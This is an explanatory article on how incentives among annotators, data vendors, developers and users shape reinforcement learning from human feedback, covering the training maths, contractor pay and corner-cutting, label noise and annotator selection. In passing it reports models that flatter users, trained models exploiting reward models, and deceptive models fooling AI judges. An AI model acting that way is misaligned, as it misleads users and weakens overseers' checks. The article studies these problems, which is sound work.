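# Misaligned incentives among annotators, developers and users in reinforcement learning from human feedback

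## How human feedback trains a model, and what each party wants from it

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method of training artificial intelligence systems, above all the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on people's judgements of their answers. After its first round of training, on huge amounts of writing, a language model can continue almost any text. That does not make it helpful or honest, and nobody knows how to write those qualities as a formula for a computer to maximise. In RLHF, people instead choose which of several answers they prefer, and developers adjust the model until it produces more of what they preferred.

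The idea behind reinforcement learning from human feedback comes from revealed preference theory, the branch of economics that infers what people want from what they choose. Christiano and colleagues popularised the modern version in 2017. By the time *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) surveyed its flaws, the method had become the main way of preparing large language models for release.

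Reinforcement learning from human feedback involves four parties. Annotators compare, rate or criticise the model's answers for pay. Data vendors recruit and manage annotators and sell their work. The developer trains the model and decides which feedback counts, and users use the resulting model. Critics say that these parties want different things, that the usual arrangement doesn't make honest, careful and far-sighted feedback the best choice for each of them, and that this makes the models worse. Judging this criticism requires some understanding of how an annotator's feedback changes a model.

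### From a click to a changed model

The developer's model writes two or more answers to a prompt, which is a question or request like one a user might type. Lambert explains in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the answers should come from the model in training or a close relative, because every model has its own writing habits and a model learns less from labels on another model's answers. An annotator reads the answers and picks one, often on a scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". Anthropic's early work used an eight-step scale. Training then usually discards the strength of the preference and keeps only a preference label, which records which answer won. The label is relative, so the preferred answer may still be wrong.

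Labels cover a tiny share of the answers a model could give, so the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, an assumption about how people choose:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The log-odds of preferring A equal A's score minus the other answer's score. If the scores are equal, people pick each answer half the time. They pick the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the gap is 1, and about 88% when it is 2. Developers fit the model by choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable, which means minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over all the labels.

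In the last step the language model itself changes. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score well. Left alone, this would push the model into odd corners where the reward model is simply mistaken, so developers add a penalty for drifting from the starting point. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives answer y, and π₀(y|x) for the same probability before this training began. The usual aim is then to maximise the average, over prompts and the model's own answers, of

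r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x))

where β sets how much drift costs.

A popular variant does without the separate reward model. The objective above has an exact solution, π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x), in which Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. Turning the equation round gives the reward in terms of the language model: r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x). In a comparison of two answers to the same prompt the Z terms cancel. Direct preference optimisation, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, therefore puts this expression straight into the Bradley-Terry formula and fits the language model to the labels by minimising

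−log σ( β log(π(A|x) / π₀(A|x)) − β log(π(B|x) / π₀(B|x)) )

summed over the pairs in which A won. This saves a good deal of computing. It changes nothing about where the labels come from.

Casper and colleagues model the annotator as a person whose desires fit some reward function and whose feedback depends on those desires, the example being judged and random noise. They warn that this framework fails to match reality in several ways. The most relevant here is that it leaves out the annotator's wage, deadlines and employer.

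### Project Lily

Real annotators have all of these. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by the news site 404 Media in September 2026, draws on instruction guides, chat channels and real prompts to show how OpenAI currently uses hundreds of contractors to read ChatGPT users' conversations. A contractor opens a dashboard, picks a task and sees what a real user typed, sometimes a whole conversation. The username is missing, but a summary above the prompt may describe what the person has used the chatbot for before and roughly where they live. The contractor writes down what the user seems to be asking for, then rates and criticises a set of ChatGPT's answers. One guide specifies a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm". The documents also show contractors training ChatGPT not to present itself as a person and to be less sycophantic, meaning less prone to telling users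 what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

In the middle step, the contractor scores the answers against what they think the user wanted. None of the three steps lets the user correct that interpretation or report later whether the advice worked. Developers may use the ratings to train a reward model, filter training examples or build a test suite. Lambert counts the collection of preference data among the most opaque parts of the process.

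Most users probably don't know that people may read their chats. Some ask ChatGPT in their prompts to keep the contents to itself. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that when Cox asked OpenAI where it tells users about this, the company did not answer but pointed to a help page after publication. Anthropic told 404 Media that it also uses human review, for users who opt in. Two ChatGPT users have filed a proposed class action over the practice, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

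A week later, a follow-up article, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), covered OpenAI's contractors more widely. It reports that projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, and that some are paid to review the others' work, partly to catch people who let a chatbot do it. Reviewers have to rely on their own judgement because they are not allowed to use AI detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable. They also cannot tell a contractor what raised their suspicion, because that would make cheating easier to hide.

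### What each party pays, wants and can see

Annotators' pay varies widely. *You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), a feature based on interviews with more than 30 workers, describes a video-tagging project that paid $16 an hour. OpenAI's Project Stagecraft, in which freelancers from many occupations write up tasks that reflect their real work, pays at least $50 an hour, according to a contractor in beSpacific's *Inside the OpenAI project where freelancers train ChatGPT*. Annotators mostly want the work to continue, which depends on satisfying a reviewer within the target time. They see the prompt, the answers and the guide, but they rarely see the customer, whom managers call "the client", and never see what happens to the user later. To them, careful work looks much like careless work but takes longer.

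Vendors are intermediaries between annotators and developers. Mercor, one of the largest, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day (The Star, *The work of helping AI destroy work*, 2026), or roughly $130 each. The money comes from a few buyers. Dzieza describes half a dozen AI companies handing out eight-figure contracts. A vendor wants the next contract, so it wants data that arrives on time and passes the customer's inspection. It can see how long a worker took and, with monitoring software, what was on the screen, but neither shows whether the worker thought about the answer. Lambert describes a recurring pattern of data companies delivering what they had promised only after the customer threatened legal or financial action.

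In what Lambert treats as a smaller contract, a developer pays about $500,000 for some six weeks of labels, delivered in weekly batches. The developer discards a larger share of the early labels than of the later ones, and hopes to see its model improve by the fourth or fifth week. It wants a model that does well on its tests and keeps its customers. The developer can see the labels, how often annotators agree and how test scores change, but not how much care went into a label. It also seldom learns what happened to the people who took the model's advice.

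Users pay a subscription or use the product for free, and their conversations sometimes become training data. They may want a working spreadsheet, a correct dose, or an honest opinion of a manuscript. They can check whether the spreadsheet works, but it is much harder to tell whether the opinion is honest, and they cannot see the instructions that shaped it. Users also do unpaid annotation when they pick the better of two answers or click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

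### The painter and the primer

Economists have long studied arrangements like this as principal-agent problems, in which one party (the principal) pays another (the agent) to act for it and cannot fully observe what the agent does. Suppose a landlord hires a painter to redo a flat and goes away for the week. The landlord is the principal and the painter is the agent. Priming the walls costs the painter $200 worth of time, but primed and unprimed walls look identical on the day of the handover, so the painter is tempted to skip the primer. Economists use the term moral hazard for this temptation to shirk when effort is costly and unobserved.

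Suppose that unprimed paint peels within a year 60% of the time and primed paint 5% of the time. The landlord could hold back part of the fee for a year and pay it only if the paint has held. Skipping the primer would then cost the painter, on average, 55% of the sum held back. If that sum is above $364, a painter who cares only about money will prime the walls, and the contract is incentive-compatible, meaning that each participant does best by acting honestly. If the landlord held back only $300, the same painter would skip the primer.

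The landlord's solution depends on a wall that anyone can inspect after a year, but many chatbot answers leave no result that can be checked this way. Like a tenant living with peeling paint, the user has to live with the results of poor annotation but has no contract with the annotator.

### The argument in premises

In these terms the critics' case runs as follows.

1. The interests of annotators, vendors, developers and users differ.
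2. Annotators, vendors and developers each earn their reward for something other than the user's benefit: an accepted task, a renewed contract, a growing product.
3. Nobody can cheaply check how far the feedback departs from what would benefit the user.
4. Training amplifies whatever the feedback contains.
5. Therefore the models come out biased or short-sighted.

The first two premises hold for almost any trade. Bakers want money and their customers want bread, but the bread is mostly fine because customers can taste it. The argument therefore depends mainly on the third premise, which is plainly false for some answers, such as code that users can run, and plausible for others, such as advice whose results take months to appear.

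The fourth premise follows from the formulas only when β is small, a condition its defenders tend to leave out. Suppose the starting model gives a flattering answer and a frank one equally often, and annotators prefer the flattering one 55 times in 100. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between them is 0.2, and the exact solution above multiplies the odds of the flattering answer by exp(0.2 / β). The trained model then flatters 88% of the time with β at 0.1 and 98% of the time with β at 0.05. With β at 1 it flatters 55% of the time, which matches the annotators' preference, so there is no amplification. A slight preference in the labels therefore becomes a strong tendency in the model when the developer sets only a weak penalty on drift from the starting model. Real training runs stop short of the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect but not its size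 in any product.

Even if all four premises are granted, the conclusion does not quite follow. Annotators who click at random shrink the reward gaps between answers without reversing their order. This wastes money and makes the model less precise, but does not bias it. The model becomes biased only if many annotators err in the same direction, and short-sighted only if they err towards answers that please before the consequences are known. Casper and colleagues give reasons to expect some bias of this kind. Instructions to satisfy certain constraints can make annotators prefer evasive answers, and a confident tone can win approval for a wrong answer. Whether such bias is common and large has to be measured.

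In 2023, Casper and colleagues observed that evaluators are often paid per example, which gives them an incentive to cut corners, and that cost pressure pushes companies to do the same, for instance by taking free data from users of their products. They also wrote that a reward model learns what people approve of, which differs from what is actually desirable, and that the trained model can exploit the difference. They classed mistakes from haste and inattention as tractable, but the fact that people can be misled as fundamental, meaning that fully solving it would require something other than RLHF.

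Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced the economists' vocabulary in a position paper, *Incentive Compatibility for AI Alignment in Sociotechnical Systems*. They call on researchers to bring incentive compatibility into AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human values and intentions. In their opening example, two greedy agents each want a whole cake, but their host wants an even split. The host rules that whoever cuts the cake chooses second, so the greedy cutter makes the slices equal. The paper then discusses auctions, where bidders have no reason to lie about what an item is worth to them if the winner pays only the second-highest bid, and contracts, where it identifies moral hazard as a risk.

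The paper only partly anticipates the complaint about RLHF, though people sometimes cite it as an early form of it. Its self-interested parties are AI systems, not annotators or vendors. RLHF appears as one existing technique among several, and the proposals are sketches without experiments. The cake-cutting rule is also hard to apply to RLHF. It works because the person who chooses first can see which slice is bigger, and in RLHF that person would have to be the user.

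*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) defines incentive-compatible mechanisms as those in which telling the truth is every participant's best strategy, even without supervision, and again applies them to models. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) devotes a section of its RLHF chapter to designing incentives for feedback.

### Do preference labels still matter?

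Three other methods now do much of what human preference labels did in 2022. The first is AI feedback, in which a language model compares answers in place of a person. The second is automatically checked rewards, in which a program tests, for example, whether a sum is right, code runs or every line of a poem starts with the letter g. The third is the rubric, a detailed checklist of what a good answer to a particular prompt contains. An expert writes the rubric once, and a human or machine grader applies it to many answers.

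Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human preference data and use AI feedback or off-the-shelf reward models. He says that, apart from preference labels, developers now want human data mainly for writing prompts and for hard tasks at the edge of what models can do. Dzieza traces this shift to worries in the industry that training on people's grades had produced chatbots that sounded smart but were still unreliable. Programming was the exception because code can be tested. AI companies set out to build tests for everything else and are paying professionals billions of dollars to write them.

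Project Lily's contractors still rate answers to everyday requests, where warmth and flattery matter and no program can determine the score. People outside the companies don't know how much such ratings count relative to AI feedback in the newest models. One of Dzieza's interviewees graded chatbot conversations for tone and for how well the bot followed instructions. Others write rubrics, grade other people's rubrics, grade answers against rubrics, write the ideal answer (a "golden output") or invent "stumpers", requests that make the model fail. A screenwriter whose essay Longreads (2026) excerpted wrote rubrics between February and April 2026, when she was hired for and dropped from seven projects.

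Developers also buy judgements about which work matters. Digital Today reports that, according to Stagecraft's training guide, the data are used to map economically relevant tasks and evaluate the model's capabilities. It adds that the vendor, Handshake AI, reviews each contribution twice, once through an expert in the field. OpenAI's recruitment page, *Contribute to real-world knowledge work*, says the company's vendor is looking for people with at least five years in a knowledge-work job.

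Whether replacing human feedback removes the incentive problem depends on what replaces it. An automatic check removes one form of the problem because the reward no longer depends on a tired annotator, and premise 3 fails because checking takes little effort. But this applies only to what a program can test, and somebody still decides what to test.

With AI feedback, a model makes each judgement instead of a paid annotator, so boredom and the need to earn money no longer affect the result. But the judging model commonly learned what counts as a good answer from earlier human feedback, and its instructions come from the developer, so influence moves from the annotator to the company. The judging model can also be fooled. Qiu and colleagues found that language models acting as judges did worse than random guessing when they faced deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size.

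Rubrics mostly move the problem to the people who write them. Workers told Dzieza that their targets tightened as projects went on. One retail expert's job was to stump a model with requests for inventory dashboards. Her target time per task fell from eight hours to five and then to three and a half, and she switched off the monitoring software and asked ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot for help. This is textbook moral hazard in a better-paid job. Dzieza interviewed only workers who chose to talk, so the interviews cannot show how often this happens or how much worse the rubrics get.

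Even so, rubrics are easier to check than preference labels, since a second expert can read a rubric and object to a particular line. But a careless rubric also does more harm than a careless label, because it skews the grading of every answer it is used on, not just one pair. If a rubric for reviewing business plans has no line for warning the client that the plan will fail, the model gets no reward for the warning, however many plans it reviews.

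## Careless annotation when effort is not observed

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took 419 seconds, about seven minutes, to pick the better of two long chatbot answers to a deliberately difficult question. Also marking particular passages added only 9% to that time, which suggests that they already spent most of it reading carefully.

Suppose a vendor pays $2 for each comparison. A careful annotator who spends seven minutes on each one earns about $17 an hour. An annotator who glances at the answers and clicks after one minute earns $120 an hour, and the vendor receives the same kind of file from both. An hourly wage removes this reward for speed, but target times bring it back. Rushing saves the most time on long answers, because annotators tend to spend longer on them. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports a median correlation of 0.47 between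 text length and annotation time.

### The annotator as a coin

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, describe careless annotation with a single number, η (the Greek letter eta). With probability η the annotator judges a pair carefully, and prefers answer A with the same probability p as careful judges in general. Otherwise the annotator flips a coin. The share of labels that favour A is then

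ηp + (1 − η)/2 = ½ + η(p − ½)

If 80% of careful judges prefer A and η, the share of labels made with care, is 0.6, careful votes for A make up 48% of all labels. Random votes for A add another 20%, so A's recorded share is 68%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the reward gap between the answers should be ln(0.80/0.20) = 1.39, but the labels imply ln(0.68/0.32) = 0.75. A still ranks higher, because random votes can move its share towards one half but never past it. The developer needs roughly three times as many labels to be equally sure that A is preferred.

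Careless annotation distorts the clearest cases most. Suppose 99% of careful judges reject an answer because it recommends a dangerous dose. The true gap is 4.60, but with η at 0.6, only 79% of the labels go against the answer, and the inferred gap is 1.35. Even if careful judges were unanimous, the labels would split 80 to 20. A reward model fitted to these labels therefore treats a dangerous dose much as it would treat a difference in taste.

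Liu and colleagues use the coin flip to represent exhaustion and lack of expertise as well as deliberate cheating. They keep η the same for every pair, which they present as a simplification. It is probably a big one, since an annotator in a hurry saves the most time by skipping the long answers. The formula also shows why a buyer has trouble seeing effort. When careful judges split evenly on a pair, p is one half, and their labels are indistinguishable from coin flips.

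### How much noise training can stand

*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) measured how wrong labels affect the finished model on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering requests helpfully. A language model with 770 million parameters wrote pairs of answers, and a larger reward model, whose judgements were treated as correct, labelled them. The researchers corrupted a chosen share of the labels, then trained the small model on the resulting labels with direct preference optimisation. They used the reward model's scores to count how often the trained model's answers beat those of the model they had started from.

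When fewer than 30% of labels were wrong, each extra 10 percentage points of error lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Even at 45%, the trained model beat its starting point more than half the time. Training made the model worse only at 50%, where the labels carry no information. Discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of error, but a stronger penalty on drift generally didn't help.

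An annotator who is always right when careful and otherwise flips a coin gets (1 − η)/2 of the labels wrong, so a 30% error rate means that η is 0.4, and 45% means that the annotator pays attention to one pair in ten. It is very uncertain whether the result carries over to today's much larger models, but if it does, developers can tolerate a good deal of random carelessness. However, the win rate counts every prompt equally, so it would barely change if a model became a little too permissive about dangerous doses.

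### Skimming

People in a hurry usually go by whatever they can judge quickly, such as length, headings or a confident tone, rather than flipping coins. Suppose the careless annotator from the example always picks the longer answer. If A is shorter, only careful annotators vote for it and its share of the votes falls to 48%. The inferred gap is now −0.08, so the reward model gives a higher score to the answer that 80% of careful annotators rejected. Buying more labels then makes the developer more confident in the wrong answer, whereas with coin flips it would increase confidence in the right one. If A is longer, its share rises to 88% and the gap to 1.99.

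Gao and colleagues did not test this, since none of their three kinds of error favoured a particular style. An older experiment in *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, compared summaries from the paper's model with those from an earlier RLHF model. They preferred the new summaries by 66% to 34%. But the new summaries were slightly longer, at 37 words against 33, and among summaries of similar length the two models did about equally well. The workers may have been skimming, or they may have read every word and liked the extra detail.

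Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for annotators who had rated the same or similar things more than once. One annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. In a dataset of harm ratings, the less consistent half of the annotators scored prompts 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half, and removing the inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict for 18.6% of prompts. The researchers conclude that the inconsistency is biased towards permissiveness.

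Random answers could explain part of that gap, though. Someone who moves a slider at random averages 50 on a 100-point scale, which looks permissive wherever careful raters average above 50. Choosing at random between two answers would favour neither.

It is also unclear how much of the inconsistency comes from carelessness. Ghafouri and colleagues report that it persisted among annotators who passed attention checks, and that personal characteristics hardly predicted it. They examined 44 cases in which an annotator gave identical answers scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion and only four to apparent confusion about the task, as when an annotator gave 47 and then 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt. But the scores don't distinguish an annotator who has no opinion about a greeting from one who isn't reading, so this classification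 depends heavily on the researchers' judgement.

### Where "over 20%" comes from

Liu and colleagues write that researchers have observed preference noise above 20% in many datasets. They cite Zhao and colleagues, *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) and *Llama 2* (2023). Gao and colleagues had listed the same four papers in a table of noise rates, but grouped them under reward models rather than people. The "noise" is the share of human labels that a trained model failed to predict.

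| Source | Human labels | Labels the model matched | Resulting "noise" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 73.2% and 71.3% (two models) | 26.8% and 28.7% |
| *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* | Reddit summaries | about 78% and 76% (two models) | about 22% and 24% |
| Cui and colleagues | Stanford's forum preferences; OpenAI's WebGPT answers | 73.7%; 65.2% | 26.3%; 34.8% |
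| *Llama 2* | Meta's safety labels; Meta's helpfulness labels | 64.5%; 63.2% | 35.5%; 36.8% |

A model can fail to match a label because the annotator was careless, the model is weak, or the answers are about equally good. How close the answers are clearly affects agreement. Meta's helpfulness model matched 81% of the helpfulness labels when the annotator had called the chosen answer significantly better, and 55% when the annotator had called it negligibly better or was unsure.

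Gao and colleagues do give one figure for people, 19 to 37%, which they attribute to crowd workers and take from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023). But the 58 human labellers in that paper's MT-bench experiment were mostly graduate students, whom the researchers considered more skilled than average crowd workers. The paper measures how often two randomly chosen judges agree, and judges can disagree without being careless. If 80% of careful judges prefer A, two of them will disagree 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time even when η is 1. With η at 0.6, they would disagree 44% of the time. "Over 20%" is therefore a fair description of how often models fail to predict labels, but it is almost no evidence of how many annotators cut corners.

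### Letting a chatbot do it

Journalism provides more direct evidence of corner-cutting. In September 2026, Cox reported that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said that people use AI "all the time" and that doing so is "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another, who admitted using AI, shared an apparent termination letter that cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. A contractor who had worked for various AI companies told Cox that they chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst.

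Reviewers check for AI use by looking for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and work that arrives very quickly. Under their instructions, they must judge the overall pattern rather than a single clue, and they may not use AI themselves, including Grammarly and translation tools. In Slack channels, people post examples and ask, "Is this AI?" These checks must produce some false alarms, because an expert who works quickly and often uses dashes can show the same signs.

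Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company replied that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, that it invests heavily in detecting misuse, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has broken the rule.

A handful of contractors and some internal documents can show that annotators use chatbots, but not how common this is. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33 to 46% of the Mechanical Turk workers they gave a summarising task had used a language model. They based this on keystroke records and a classifier that spots machine-written text. The study dates from June 2023 and used a task that suits chatbots well, and they warned that the result might not carry over to other work. An annotator who only has to click A or B saves less effort by asking a chatbot.

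A label from a chatbot carries some information and may even be good. In *PRBench* (2025), a test of professional reasoning, experts and language models judged whether answers met each line of a rubric. The experts agreed with one another at a Cohen's kappa of 0.59, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed with the experts at 0.60. But a thousand annotators who consult the same chatbot supply something close to one opinion repeated a thousand times. The chatbot's mistakes then bias the labels in one direction, as skimming does, and the developer unknowingly pays human rates for AI feedback.

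### Fourteen dollars, four hundred dollars

Pay for this work varies widely. Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*, citing a Bloomberg investigation, reported that contractors reviewed answers from Google's chatbot, then called Bard, at high speed for as little as $14 an hour. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models*, also citing Bloomberg, reported that recruiters were offering up to $400 an hour to civil rights attorneys, $170 to specialists in condensed matter physics and up to $120 to software engineers. These are advertised rates, and monthly earnings depend on how much work people get.

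Figures for the lower end come from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, which combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 in-depth interviews. The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, produced it with TechEquity, which campaigns on work in the technology industry. The union has an interest in showing that data workers need a union, and dissatisfied workers may have been more likely to answer the survey.

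The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. About two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they were paid for that time. Someone who works 29 hours at $15 and waits another eight unpaid earns $11.76 an hour overall. The report also describes unpaid training and unclear evaluation metrics.

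Of the workers with a set time per task, more than half said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% of all respondents said they regularly received tasks they weren't adequately trained for. If the workers are right about the time limits, part of the problem isn't moral hazard. An annotator who has three minutes for seven minutes of reading can't choose to be careful, so the time limit puts a ceiling on η.

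Annotators who complain may risk their jobs. Workers at GlobalLogic, a contractor whose staff rate answers for Google's Gemini, released a letter in April 2025 demanding better pay parity and job security, according to The Nation (2025). AFP reported that almost 250 people there lost their jobs that September, after several had complained about pay discrepancies. This timing does not prove that the complaints caused the dismissals.

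Higher rates haven't brought security either. Dzieza's feature, which also appeared in Chinese as 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), describes a former journalist who goes by Katya. She found Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting at $45 an hour and up, and was still out of work when she was invited to apply weeks later. She wrote model answers and grading criteria for the company, but the project stopped two days after she started, and a supervisor announced its cancellation a few days later. She had been saving for the first and last months' rent on a flat. Mercor's next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and graded chatbot conversations until she had to sleep.

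The same thing happened on a much larger scale in 2025, when Mercor ended a Meta project called Musen that had employed more than 5,000 people at its peak. In Business Insider's *An AI startup powering Meta and OpenAI cut thousands of workers*, several of them said they had recently heard the project would run until the end of the year. Mercor then offered workers a similar project at lower pay. Mercor called the information "inaccurate" but declined to say what was wrong with it. Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes even specialists earning $150 an hour or more as expendable.

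### Do bad conditions make bad labels?

AWU-CWA and TechEquity argue that workers' lack of control over their work leads to riskier AI systems. This is plausible, but a survey of workers can't establish it without a test of their labels.

Speed alone is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), annotators compared 60 pairs of stories, with median times per pair ranging from 108 to 418 seconds. The researchers kept the fastest annotator, a professional reader with a steady pace. Excluding that person would have changed the overall win rates by only 0.2 to 1.9 points, although one person has a limited effect on a group average. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) averaged less than a minute per judgement, a seventh of the time annotators spent on the long, difficult pairs described earlier.

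While building Llama 2, Meta's researchers found that example answers from different annotation platforms and vendors could produce markedly different model performance. Pay could be one reason, but so could how annotators were recruited and trained, or how clear their instructions were.

In theory, a high wage makes people careful mainly by giving them something to lose. Suppose a shortcut saves an annotator $50 worth of effort and reviewers catch one shortcut in fifty. An annotator who cares only about money will resist it if dismissal would cost more than $2,500 in future earnings. A job that pays $30 an hour more than the next best option meets that threshold if it lasts another 84 hours, but Katya's first project lasted two days. If annotators expect the work to end soon anyway, a high rate does little to deter shortcuts, so sudden project closures may reduce label quality more than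 modest pay does.

A higher rate also attracts annotators who know more, but they may still be careless. An expert who is right 95% of the time when careful, but is careful with only 60% of the pairs and guesses at random on the rest, labels 77% of them correctly. An amateur who reads every pair and is right 75% of the time does almost as well for a fraction of the price.

The move to better-paid experts has not ended corner-cutting. Mercor says it hires people for their expertise and judgement, but it still has to remove some for giving the work to a chatbot, and the retail expert in Dzieza's feature also used chatbots. It is unknown whether experts do this less often than workers paid $15 an hour. A developer could find out, at a small cost compared with a $500,000 labelling contract, by giving the same pairs, some of them twice, to annotators randomly assigned to different pay rates and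 deadlines.

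## Whose judgements are collected and how combining them produces bias

Suppose a user asks a chatbot who won the 2020 US presidential election. One draft answer names Joe Biden, and the other politely declines to take a side. An annotator prefers the refusal. Whether this label is a mistake depends on what annotators are supposed to provide. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three possibilities.

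Suppose an annotator prefers a chatbot answer that avoids saying who won the 2020 US presidential election. How the developer should treat that label depends on the annotator's role. Annotators may extend the developer's own judgement to cases its staff have no time for. The label is then an error the developer can overrule if its guide tells the chatbot to answer factual questions plainly, but correct if the guide tells the chatbot to keep out of disputed elections. Annotators may instead provide evidence. Biden won, so the label is poor evidence about which answer is accurate, but it is good evidence about what one member of the public wants. Or annotators may have an authority of their own because they represent the population, as a small, randomly selected legislature would. The label is then a legitimate vote, even if the developer dislikes it.

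Coyne would give annotators authority over this question because a refusal raises issues of democratic legitimacy, even though the fact is clear. That is debatable, since it would let a majority keep a plain fact out of a chatbot's answers. Calling a pool of annotators biased means little without a stated standard. A pool of San Francisco graduates would represent the public badly, but it might apply a San Francisco company's judgement very well. On a question about drug doses, the annotators' medical knowledge would matter more than their politics.

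Developers have rarely stated which role they had in mind. OpenAI came close in 2022, when the researchers behind InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote that they were aligning the model "to our preferences". When hiring annotators, they set a soft cutoff at 75% agreement with their own judgements. That year, Anthropic did not filter its workers by agreement and let them interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit. Coyne warns against mixing the roles. A developer that claims to consult the public but drops annotators who disagree with its staff is presenting its own decisions as the public's.

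### Who gets hired

Vendors have business reasons to recruit people who will work for low pay, are available, speak the right language fluently and quickly agree with the guidelines. Alsagheer, Kamal and Kamal (2025), in *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe outsourcing to lower-cost countries such as Kenya and the Philippines as standard practice. Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, say that developers reduce noise by choosing similar annotators, for instance English-speaking Westerners. These accounts are hard to reconcile, and neither provides data on who is in any current annotator pool.

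Developers often prefer annotators who agree with them. Agreement is an easy way to check quality, but it also falls when careful people honestly differ. Suppose applicants must match the developer's answers on at least 15 of 20 test questions. Members of one group match on 80% of questions and members of another on 70%, because their views differ slightly more from the developer's. About 80% of the first group will pass, but only 42% of the second. If the second group makes up a fifth of the applicants, it will make up only 11% of those hired. This can happen without anyone intending it, and the users affected by the result have no say in the test.

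Alsagheer and colleagues recommend more screening of annotators. In their experiment, participants judged answers to multiple-choice reasoning questions in two rounds. Those who did well on a test of rationality gave the same verdict in the second round 92% of the time, compared with 45% for those who did badly. The experiment had only ten participants, so it is weak evidence even for tasks with a right answer. On questions of tact or offence, screening against an expert's answers could simply remove people whose standards differ from the expert's.

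### Do different annotators produce different models?

Early studies compared models' opinions with polls. In 2023, for example, Santurkar and colleagues published OpinionQA, which uses Pew Research surveys to compare models with 60 groups of Americans. Newer work also trains models on different groups' feedback, which is a more direct test.

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each rated five chatbot answers to gender-related prompts for toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. Men rated answers 18% less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. These percentages come from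 a regression on a five-point scale, so they probably describe odds rather than distances along the scale.

The researchers then trained seven small models on equal amounts of feedback from each group. Women's feedback produced less toxic answers than men's. Liberals' feedback produced more emotionally aware answers than conservatives' did, and White participants' feedback produced more emotionally aware answers than Black participants' did. The differences were only 3 to 5 percentage points. They also depend on scores from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, and those scores may match some groups' judgements of emotional awareness more closely than others'.

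How the researchers combined the ratings mattered more than who gave them. Training on every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242 on the study's scale, compared with 0.158 when they kept only the majority rating and 0.039 when they kept only unanimous ratings. Keeping every rating also gives the model more examples to learn from, but this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because averaging leaves one rating per answer and still lowered toxicity by 0.229. Majority voting apparently discarded useful information about how strongly some people objected to an answer.

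*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) examined seven public reward models. For each survey question, Elle converted the rewards for the possible answers into probabilities and compared these with each demographic group's answers. The models differed considerably in how closely they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest match was similar across models (average rank correlation 0.67). The closest match was with people from the American South with less formal education. Telling a reward model which group to favour did not remove the pattern.

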